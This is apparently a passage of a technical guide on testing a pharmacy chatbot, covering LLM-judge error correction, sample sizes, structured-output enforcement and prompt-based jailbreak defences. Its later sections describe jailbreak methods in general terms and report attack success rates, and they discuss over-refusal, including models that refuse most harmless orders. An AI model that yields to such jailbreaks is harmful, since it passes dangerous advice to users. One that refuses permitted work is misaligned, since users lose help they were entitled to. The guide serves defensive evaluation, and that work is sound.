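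Large tests mostly use a second language model as the judge, and its verdict depends heavily on its instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks, separated the prompts from the scoring method, and tried every combination on 13 open models. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, rated 97% of the replies unsafe. Another benchmark's scorer, which requires specific harmful detail, rated only 12% of the same replies unsafe. Changing the scorer generally moved the results more than changing the prompts, although with 13 models they call this finding suggestive. Before testing, the pharmacy should decide whether "some people do need a higher dose, so ask your doctor" breaks the dosing rule.

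Judges also make mistakes under clear instructions. Some mostly raise false alarms, and others mostly miss violations. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human checked a judge's verdicts on 855 replies and found 112 false alarms and two misses. The judge rated 33.6% of the replies unsafe, while the human rated 20.7% unsafe. *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, found the opposite pattern in three judge models, whose misses outnumbered their false alarms by up to twenty to one.

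If the error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let *v* be the true violation rate, *a* the share of violations that the judge flags, and *b* the share of clean replies that it passes. The share of replies it flags is then, on average,

*f* = *a* *v* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *v*)

and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*f* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests. Suppose the pharmacy's judge catches 90% of dosing violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean answers. If the true violation rate is 1%, the judge flags 5.85% of answers, and most of those flags are false alarms. A better prompt that halves the true rate to 0.5% lowers the flagged share only to 5.43%, so the improvement looks small.

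The accuracy of the correction is limited by the estimates of *a* and *b*, which come from a sample labelled by people. With 200 clean answers in that sample, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, however many answers the judge scores. That is larger than the 1% rate the pharmacy wants to measure. When violations are rare, the pharmacy would do better to have a pharmacist read every flagged answer and check a random sample of the rest for missed violations.

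A judge's error rates may also differ between the labelled sample and the full test. In the human-labelled set used by Maple and colleagues, the judge passed 16.4% of violating replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of replies in any test, even if none were unsafe, but it flagged only 18.7% in the full test under attack. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower there, and correcting the result with the labelled set's error rates would give a negative violation rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge errs equally often on different models. The same caution applies when comparing two prompts that produce answers in different styles. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between safety judges and reports its results under several of them.

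### How many cases are enough

Even with perfect scoring, a test covers only a sample of what customers might type. Suppose it finds no violations in *n* independent cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is very nearly

*p* = 3 / *n*

One of the prompts found by Dong and colleagues had no safety failures in 128 AdvBench requests, but its true failure rate could still be about 2.3% (3/128). At that rate, an assistant that answered a million requests a day would produce about 23 violations daily if one request in a thousand were like these, and about 23,000 if all of them were. Few real assistants receive only harmful requests. AdvBench is also repetitive, so 128 of its requests probably carry less information than 128 independent ones. To show that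 a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure.

When there are some failures, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and a range of about two standard errors on either side covers the true rate 95% of the time. With the same prompt, the assistant refused ten of 128 harmless requests, or 7.8%. The standard error is 2.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12.5%. The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it then gives a standard error of zero.

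Comparing two prompts on the same cases makes a test more sensitive. Suppose the old prompt fails 30 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 20. If these are treated as two separate samples, they don't clearly show which prompt is better. But if the new prompt fixed 12 old failures and caused only two new ones, the evidence that it is better is much stronger. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time.

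Published comparisons often omit uncertainty estimates and statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used either when comparing results.

### Repeated runs, new wording and held-out cases

Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a tester should run each case more than once. Repeated runs show which cases fail occasionally, but they don't replace new cases. If 100 questions are run ten times each, and five fail every time while the others never fail, the violation rate is 5%. The standard error would be 0.7 percentage points if the 1,000 runs were independent, but it is 2.2 because there are only 100 different questions.

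Testing several phrasings of the same question, such as "Can I take a fourth tablet?" and "Three aren't working, what now?", shows how easily a rule fails when the wording changes. A tester should count these phrasings as one group when calculating the uncertainty.

Deployers usually revise a prompt after seeing where it fails, so the cases they use for revision soon stop being a fair test. Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on the same cases has a similar effect. If 20 prompts each have a true violation rate of 5% and violations occur independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one prompt shows two or fewer violations in 128 cases, a measured rate of at most 1.6%. Testing that prompt on fresh cases would reveal the error.

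Test cases have to be separate from the cases used for training or search. Shang and colleagues trained their guard on 698 simulated business scenarios, tested it on 254 others, and removed near-duplicates between the two sets. Dong and colleagues list 520 AdvBench requests for their search and 128 for evaluation. AdvBench has only 520 requests, so the two sets may overlap.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

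Most attack tests use a fixed list of hostile inputs, which makes results comparable across prompts and repeatable after each revision. Maple and colleagues keep their list private so that developers can't train against it. Each of their attacks is a single message that doesn't change in response to the model's replies.

A real attacker can read a refusal and try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may do better. Shang and colleagues let their attacker develop new strategies from its earlier results while they trained the guard, but they measured the final success rate on a fixed set of cases, so that rate doesn't show how well the guard would resist someone who had studied it.

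Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers define success differently. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published rates, partly because some studies count any reply that isn't an outright refusal, while others count only replies that achieve the harmful aim. Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if the study also reports its definition of success, the number of attempts allowed, and what the attacker knew about the defence.

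## Output format

A reply in a required format can succeed at three levels. It parses if a program can read it as JSON. A schema is a formal description of the fields and the kind of value each may hold, and the reply matches it if every required field is there with a permitted value. Its values are correct if they fit the customer's message and the pharmacy's records.

Suppose a customer writes that ibuprofen made her dizzy and that she wants to talk to a pharmacist. The assistant might produce any of these replies:

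| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| `Of course! {"reply": "Connecting you now.", "product": "ibuprofen", "handover": true}` | Doesn't parse, because of the words before the bracket |
| `{"reply": "Connecting you now.", "product": "ibuprofen", "handover": "yes"}` | Parses, but doesn't match the schema, which allows only true or false |
| `{"reply": "Try resting for an hour.", "product": "ibuprofen", "handover": false}` | Parses and matches the schema, but the customer never reaches a pharmacist |
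| `{"reply": "Connecting you now.", "product": "ibuprofen", "handover": true}` | Succeeds at all three levels |

The pharmacy's software would catch the first two failures. The third reply causes no error, so the pharmacy may not learn of it until the customer complains.

### Valid format, wrong values

Leading models now rarely return JSON that fails to parse or breaks the requested schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, all in the prompt. On 5,000 text passages, GPT-5.4's replies parsed and matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% agreed with the reference answer in every field. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 98.4% and 45.9%. The weakest model on format, GPT-OSS 20B, matched the schema in 85.8% of its replies.

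The low figures partly reflect strict scoring. A model that writes "United States" gets no credit if the reference answer is "American". One of the published schemas also includes a free-text field for reasoning, where two good answers would rarely match word for word. GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of individual fields right. Other errors were real and would be hard to spot. One model gave the age range of a product's target market as "25 to 35", but the lower limit in the meeting transcript was 15.

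Models can also format a tool call correctly but get its content wrong. In tests by Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B put every call in valid JSON but chose the right function and arguments only about 55% of the time. When no available tool suited the request, Mistral correctly made no call in only 46% of cases. A pharmacy assistant with this problem might look up an order when a customer asked about opening hours.

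### What each prompting technique adds

The simplest technique is to describe the format, but results vary widely among small models. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave open models a template with a reasoning field and an answer field, and asked for valid JSON. On school maths problems, 98.2% of the replies from Qwen3.5 9B parsed, compared with 62.6% from Qwen3 8B and 0.2% from Gemma 2 9B.

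The task also affects the parse rate, which fell to 60.4% when Qwen3.5 9B had to join the last letters of eight names instead. Many of the failed replies contained valid JSON, but the models had put it after an explanation of their reasoning or wrapped it in a Markdown code block. A few lines of code could remove the wrapping, but the website would fail without them.

Adding the schema and a worked example to the prompt helps a lot. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on extracting details from 995 workplace emails, such as sick notes and IT requests. It compared five set-ups, which differed in the prompt's contents and in whether the serving software enforced the specific schema, only valid JSON, or nothing.

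| Schema and example in prompt | Enforced by software | Fully correct | No usable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any JSON | 2,271 | 726 |
| Yes | Any JSON | 6,800 | 445 |
| Yes | Nothing | 7,791 | 1,597 |
| No | The schema | 6,129 | 135 |
| Yes | The schema | 7,646 | 18 |

Each row covers 21,890 replies. With JSON enforced in both cases, adding the schema and example to the prompt tripled the number of fully correct replies. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since without them the models had to guess the field names. Enforcing the schema as well almost eliminated unusable replies, most of which came from one family of small models, but it didn't produce more correct ones. Wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 with the prompt alone to 20,652, as some replies that had failed visibly now failed unnoticed.

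The emails don't show how much of the benefit comes from the example and how much from the schema. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of examples separately, in a task where models joined the last letters of four names and answered in plain text. With no examples, a simple text-matching program found the right answer in 32.1% of Qwen3 4B's replies, while a second model that extracted answers from free-form reasoning got 57.5% right. With four examples, the figures rose to 75.5% and 76.4%. The examples taught the model to put its answer where the program looked for it, and the model also got more answers right. Qwen3.5 9B scored 85.9% without examples and gained only about two points with four.

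Repeating the rule at the end of the input seems most useful when something in the conversation competes with it, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues. On ordinary questions, a model that already returns valid JSON in 99.97% of cases has little room to improve.

A parser is better than the model at finding a missing bracket in a reply, because it is faster and never gets it wrong. Asking the model to check its own reply makes more sense for values, such as whether the customer requested a pharmacist. But the model may repeat the misreading that caused the error, and Mu and colleagues got only mixed results from self-editing.

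### Markdown and length

Some format rules have no exact schema. Chat assistants often write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and tables, and a deployer may want these arranged in a particular way. *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) asked four small models to reorganise documents to a given Markdown layout without changing the content. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 0.954 and 0.971 out of 1 for structure. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no score had changed by more than 0.01.

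The structure score measures how similar a language model's summary of the reply is to its summary of a reference document. It doesn't count broken rules, so a reply with a broken table could still score well, and high scores don't show that prompting has nearly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such errors. A deployer who cares about tables should count their columns with a program.

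Models also follow numerical limits on length only loosely. Verma asked Qwen3 8B to keep its reasoning within a set number of tokens. With a limit of 256, it used 433 on average and exceeded the limit on 82.5% of problems. With a limit of 1,024, it used 735. The length depended more on the problem than on the instruction. Software can stop generation at an exact number of tokens, but this may cut off the end of the reply, including the closing bracket of a JSON object.

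### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is a form of hard enforcement. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Before the model generates each token, a checker identifies which tokens in the vocabulary could still lead to a valid output. The software sets the probability of all the others to zero, and the model picks from the remaining tokens.

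For the pharmacy's three fields, generation would go roughly as follows:

1. The only permitted first character is an opening bracket, so the reply can't begin with "Of course!".
2. The field name `"reply"` has to come next, followed by a colon and a quotation mark.
3. Inside the quotation marks almost any text is allowed, and the model writes freely until it closes them. The same happens for `product`.
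4. After `"handover":` the only permitted values are `true` and `false`.
5. The closing bracket ends the reply.

Suppose that at step 4 the model gives `"yes"` a probability of 60%, `true` 30% and `false` 10%. The checker removes `"yes"`, and the software rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If *Z* is the total probability of the permitted tokens, each permitted token *t* gets

*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *Z*

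Here *Z* is 0.4, so `true` rises to 75% and `false` to 25%. The value is now certain to be valid, but the customer still has a 25% chance of not reaching a pharmacist.

A schema can also restrict content to some extent. If the pharmacy lists every medicine it stocks as a permitted value of `product`, the model can't invent a brand, though it can still choose the wrong one from the list.

A naive checker has to test every token in the model's vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3 has about 128,000. Faster methods do much of this work in advance. In Verma's tests on two small models, generation took only 1.05 to 1.27 times as long with JSON enforced. Enforcing a format can even save time, because the software can insert fixed text such as field names without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured about 6 milliseconds per token with Guidance, an engine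 that does this, and 15 for the same model without constraints. Other engines took about twice as long as the unconstrained model.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only the schema features that the software supports. JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, can express complicated conditions, such as requiring one field only when another has a certain value. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six systems on most of them. They recorded how many schemas each system accepted and how often its outputs for those schemas were valid.

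| Schemas | Valid output, prompt only | Valid output, Guidance | Accepted by OpenAI | Valid output when OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 97% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 92% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 100% |

The first two columns of results come from a model with only one billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how well a leading model would do with a prompt alone. The figures for OpenAI's service reflect a cautious design, since it rejected most of the larger schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted. The pharmacy's three-field schema would fall into a group that Geng and colleagues excluded because it was too easy.

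An engine that doesn't support a schema feature can refuse the schema or ignore the feature. Refusal is safer because the deployer finds out at once. Suppose the pharmacy requires an extra field with a reason whenever `handover` is true. An engine that ignores this condition would let the model leave the reason out, and the pharmacy might wrongly assume the engine was enforcing the rule. When Geng and colleagues ran the official JSON Schema tests, which cover 45 groups of features, the engine XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 groups. Guidance did so in only one group, but in 25 groups it failed to process at least one schema.

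These figures date from early 2025, and the services have probably improved since. But *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still accepted only part of the JSON Schema language. With a 369-field schema for company filings, neither prompting nor the structured modes produced any valid output.

Replies can also reach the token limit before they are complete. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, only 88.4% of Qwen3.5 2B's maths replies parsed with the format enforced, probably because some reached the 600-token limit before the final bracket. In a test on 115 long meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues had the providers enforce their schemas. The share of valid replies rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. They don't explain the fall, which amounts to about seven replies. Deployers should therefore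 keep validating the output even when the provider promises compliance.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where a fixed list of answers rules out irrelevant ones. Most models did about as well as with no format when they first answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer to the format.

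Critics replied that weak prompts and badly designed schemas were to blame. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with prompts written by one of these critics, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with constraints than without. On school maths it scored 80.1% without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with the four engines they tried.

Two possible effects of requiring JSON had been conflated. Asking for it may distract the model from the problem, and enforcing it may push the model towards tokens it wouldn't otherwise choose. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated these effects by running the same prompts with and without enforcement on six open models, using maths, science and logic questions. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss remained when the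 prompt included the schema or examples.

Lee and colleagues think the loss occurs because a required format changes how much the model reasons in writing. Formatted replies were a median of 162 tokens shorter than free ones, and right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But when the researchers enforced XML, an older notation for structured text, instead of JSON, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

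Verma found the opposite pattern in three open models. Asking for JSON raised accuracy on school maths in two of them and lowered it by 3.4 points in the third, Llama 3.1 8B. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3 8B, 4.4 in GPT-OSS 20B and 25.3 in Llama. Geng and colleagues had found a small gain from enforcement with the same Llama model on the same kind of problem, so the loss must depend on details such as the prompt, schema, engine or scoring, and not only on the model.

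In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues offered a proof that enforcement does no harm when the prompt asks for the same format that the grammar enforces. Take the model's reasoning as given, and let *c* be the correct answer, written in the required format. Every token of *c* is permitted, so the rescaling described above can only raise its probability:

*P*′(*c*) = *P*(*c*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

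Each *Z* is at most 1, so *P*′(*c*) is at least as large as *P*(*c*). If the model always picks its most likely token and would have written the correct answer without the mask, the mask allows every token it picks and the output stays the same.

The proof is sound, but it counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. Geng and colleagues give a toy example in which a model is about to write "89,000" and the grammar forbids commas. After writing "89", the model might continue to "890000". Under the proof's definition, the constraint does no harm, since "89,000" was already wrong. A more lenient scorer, or a human reader, would conclude that the constraint had ruined a right answer. Such differences in scoring may explain some of the conflicting results.

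The same definition inflates some of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues measured. Enforcing the format and the type of answer raised Qwen3 8B's score on school maths from 56.7% to 90.9%, but more than a third of its unconstrained replies had counted as wrong because they didn't parse. Qwen3.5 9B, whose replies nearly always parsed, rose only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays the same. If the grammar also constrains the reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect can be positive or negative. They tested nine models on maths problems, both with all the reasoning inside a JSON field and with free reasoning followed by a short JSON answer. With the format enforced in both cases, eight models did better with free reasoning and the ninth did equally well either way.

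Other reports also disagree. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that format enforcement raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered the accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a much larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

Researchers disagree less about how to fix the problem than about what causes it. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second call. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden passage before its visible reply improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. The pharmacy could use either method without adding a field to its JSON, though both make the customer wait longer. It should also compare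 accuracy with and without format enforcement on its own questions, since the published results don't predict how a particular model will perform with a particular schema.

### Validating and retrying

A deployer can also let the model reply without constraints, check the reply with a program, and ask again if the check fails. If 5% of replies fail and each attempt is independent, the chance that three in a row fail is

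0.05³ = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. A pharmacy assistant that gives 2,000 answers a day would go from 100 invalid replies daily to about one every four days. The cost is small, since the average question would need only about 1.05 attempts.

Failures on repeated attempts aren't independent, because the cause is often in the input. A customer who pastes in a label full of quotation marks and brackets creates the same difficulty on every attempt. If input *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the share of inputs that fail three times is the average of *p*ᵢ³, which is at least as large as the cube of the average *p*ᵢ.

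Suppose that half of the 5% comes from questions on which the model always fails, and the other half from random slips on the remaining questions. Three attempts remove almost all the slips but none of the consistent failures, so the final failure rate is 2.5%, or 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 8,000. The pharmacy still has 50 invalid replies a day.

Retrying would rarely fix some published failures. Gemma 2 9B produced JSON that parsed on only 0.2% of maths problems, so three independent attempts would succeed on about 0.6%. Retrying also rarely helps when the deployer has set the model to always pick the most likely token, because the second reply will usually be the same as the first.

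Changing something between attempts helps. The software can add the exact error to the input, for example that `handover` must be true or false, not "yes". Such feedback helped in the coding tests by Ding and colleagues, but Gemini 3 Pro still failed most of the tasks it retried. The software could also switch to a different model, which may fail on different questions.

If the last attempt fails, the pharmacy's code can send a prepared object with a short apology and `handover` set to true. The website then always receives valid JSON, and customers are passed to a pharmacist when the model can't produce a valid reply to their question. But the check covers only the format, so if the model returns a well-formed reply with `handover` wrongly set to false, the software accepts it.

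## Safety rules

A reply can pass every format check and still contain dangerous dosing advice, so the pharmacy's prompt also needs to influence the model's judgement. Researchers have mostly tested this with broader rules, such as refusing to help with fraud or violence. Many of their tests use jailbreaks, messages designed to make a model ignore its safety training, for instance by asking it to play a character with no rules.

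### How the main methods work

The simplest method is a general safety instruction in the system prompt. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses one as a baseline. Under this instruction, the model should refuse harmful, illegal or unethical requests and offer a safe alternative where possible. The instruction doesn't define harm, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

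Self-Reminder, from *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023), puts a sentence before each user message telling ChatGPT to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content, and repeats it after the message. Xie and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where reminders help people stick to their intentions. Many jailbreaks tell the model that it is in a special "mode", and they expected that text surrounding the whole message could keep the model in a responsible mode.

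A reminder to be safe doesn't specify whether safety matters more than helpfulness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) think jailbreaks succeed because models have no clear ranking of the two. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* presents their method, goal prioritisation, which uses a prompt that puts safety first and gives two worked examples. In the pharmacy's examples, the assistant might answer a question about storing insulin and refuse to help forge a prescription. Each example includes a short analysis, before the reply, of whether the request conflicts with the ranking. For each new request, the model writes its own analysis, which the deployer's software can hide from the user.

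In their 2026 comparison of defences, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe two other methods that use parts of this recipe. In-context defence adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt for the model to imitate, such as harmful requests followed by refusals. Intention analysis has the model work out what the user wants before it replies. For example, a request for a story in which a chemist explains how to forge a prescription looks like a request for fiction, but the model should be more likely to refuse once it has written that the user wants to know how to forge prescriptions.

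Researchers use these names loosely. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework*, "Self-Reminder" is a method in which the model writes feedback on its previous answer and adds it to later prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) keeps the original wording, so it tells models with a quite different design to be "a responsible ChatGPT". A weak result for Self-Reminder in a recent paper may therefore be poor evidence of what a carefully written prompt could do.

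### Results from 2023 and 2024

Xie and colleagues tested Self-Reminder by combining 58 jailbreaks with ten harmful requests. It cut the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 67.2% to 19.3%. The starting figure is high partly because they kept only jailbreaks that had worked on unprotected ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. The rate fell from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had not focused on safety, it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%.

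The reminder worked better against openly malicious requests, such as asking for a blackmail letter, than against requests for misinformation. Xie and colleagues suggest that safety training had covered malicious requests more thoroughly and that words like "blackmail" make them easier to recognise. Questions covered by the pharmacy's dosing rule are probably closer to the misinformation requests, since a customer asking about a fourth tablet uses no alarming words.

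Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 combinations of 50 jailbreaks and 20 harmful questions. The table shows attack success rates for some of their models.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 version | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| ChatGPT, 2024 version | 52.1% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4, 2023 version | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4, 2024 version | 11.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
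| Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

For the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the rate rose from 3.6% to 10.8% without the two worked examples and to 10.5% without the analysis. Both figures are still well below Self-Reminder's 28.1%, which suggests that the ranking itself matters, although the researchers didn't test it alone. The exact wording mattered less, as ChatGPT averaged 4.5% across seven versions of the prompt with different examples or a rephrased instruction.

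This defence reduced the quality of weaker models' answers more. On 80 ordinary questions, a judge preferred Vicuna 7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 72.5% of the time without the defence and 50.0% with it. ChatGPT's rate fell from 96.3% to 87.5%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues think that stronger models follow the instruction more precisely and so are better at treating harmless questions as harmless.

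### Eleven defences on six small models

Four of the 11 defences in the July 2026 comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues only add text to the prompt: Self-Reminder, goal prioritisation, in-context defence and intention analysis. The others mostly filter or alter the request, check the answer, or run the model several times. Self-Defend, which had the best safety scores, is hard to classify. In its original design, a second copy of the model screens each request, so it is an external check.

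The test used XSTest's unsafe prompts, which are plain requests, not jailbreaks. The paper lists 250 unsafe prompts and 200 safe ones, but XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe. The paper's percentages fit the real counts, since most rates for unsafe prompts are multiples of 0.5% (one in 200) and most rates for safe prompts are multiples of 0.4% (one in 250). The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each model accepted.

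| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritisation | In-context defence | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 18.1% | 21.0% | 7.5% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | not tested | 11.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 3.0% | 25.6% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 27.8% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 26.0% | 7.0% |
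| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 15.6% | 9.0% |

Goal prioritisation more than halved the rate on DeepSeek and more than tripled it on Llama. With about 200 requests per test, the standard error of each difference is between three and four percentage points, so either result is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences in the table, such as Qwen2's rise from 15.0% to 18.6%, could easily be due to chance.

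All six models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current leading models, so the figures are a poor guide to how a new model would respond. Still, the figures show that a published safety prompt can make some models less safe.

Some of the gains came from models becoming more cautious in general. On DeepSeek, goal prioritisation raised full refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 6.8% to 20.9%, a larger change than the drop in accepted unsafe requests. The trade-off was better on Mistral, where acceptance of unsafe requests fell by 17 percentage points and refusals of safe ones rose by about six.

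Intention analysis lowered acceptance on five of the six models, but it also made them refuse ordinary questions more often. On a set of real user questions, full refusals rose from 1.6% to 14.2% for DeepSeek and from 1.6% to 9.8% for Qwen2. In-context defence caused fewer refusals of ordinary questions but mostly had little effect on safety.

The effect on other tasks was sometimes drastic. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured it on three of the models, and the next table shows those models' accuracy on school maths problems.

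| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritisation | In-context defence | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 48% | 8% | 81% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 54% | 48% | 54% | 1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80% | 75% | 2% | 78% | 30% |

On multiple-choice health questions, Llama and Qwen2 each scored 7% with goal prioritisation, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among the usual ten options. This suggests that the scoring program often found no answer, perhaps because the prompt asks for an analysis followed by a reply. The models may therefore be better at arithmetic than their scores suggest. Answers that a program can't find would still be a serious problem for a pharmacy whose website expects three JSON fields.

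Self-Reminder reduced Llama's accuracy on the health questions from 53% to 15% but Qwen2's only from 49% to 48%, although the two models are similar in size.

### Safety prompts on newer models

A safety prompt can still make a large difference to a recent model when the harm is hard to recognise. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of its input. Models often complied with these requests, even though they almost always refused the same requests when stated openly. The researchers then added a system prompt asking the model to consider, before responding, whether the combined information could cause harm.

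| Model | Safe responses, no prompt | Safe responses, with prompt | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The scoring was lenient for both unsafe responses and over-refusals. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the worst of five scores, for completely fulfilling the harmful request, so some "safe" responses may have contained harmful material. Only complete refusals of harmless but sensitive requests counted as over-refusals.

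Whether GPT-5.2's trade is worthwhile depends on who uses the assistant. Let *h* be the share of sensitive requests that are harmful, *s* the reduction in the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response, and *r* the increase in over-refusal. The number of harmless requests refused for each unsafe response prevented is then

*r*(1 − *h*) / (*s* × *h*)

For GPT-5.2, *r* is 0.11 and *s* is 0.21. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, the prompt causes about 52 unnecessary refusals for every unsafe response it prevents. If half are harmful, it causes about one unnecessary refusal for every two unsafe responses it prevents. The share of harmful requests at a pharmacy is probably closer to one in 100. Those requests would also rarely be as well disguised as the ones in the test, which would make *s* smaller and increase the number of unnecessary refusals per unsafe response prevented.

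Self-Reminder did much less for the least safe models in a test of a simulated hospital robot. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. They applied Self-Reminder to the 17 models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of cases. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and no model improved by more than 13 percentage points.

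GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the 2024 version of ChatGPT in the jailbreak tests, was one of the 17. With Self-Reminder, attacks on it succeeded 20.2% of the time in those tests, but it still violated medical ethics in at least 80% of the robot cases. The reminder's wording may be part of the reason, because it warns against harmful "content", whereas the robot's model outputs commands to move or pick things up.

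The reminder had no consistent effect on over-refusal across the 17 models, but it raised the share of harmless orders that MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused from 7.0% to 96.3%. A deployer who uses only one model would not see this failure in an average over several.

Some recent models are cautious even without a safety prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless orders, compared with an average of 11.9% for all 72 models. Telling such a model what it is allowed to do may help more than adding another warning.

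### Principles and detailed rules

A deployer can write a safety policy as a few broad principles or as a long list of specific rules. For example, a pharmacy could tell the model to put the customer's safety first and to explain why it declines a request. Or it could tell the model to state the label's dose limit, never approve a higher dose, and refer questions about children to a pharmacist. Principles may cover cases nobody foresaw, but they leave more to the model's interpretation than specific rules do.

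A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment compared principles with rules. It used a minimal prompt of a few sentences, a set of eight principles and about 30 lines of rules, and tested every combination of the three as well as no prompt, for a total of eight configurations. Both models were small versions of DeepSeek R1, one with little safety training and the other, RealSafe, with a lot.

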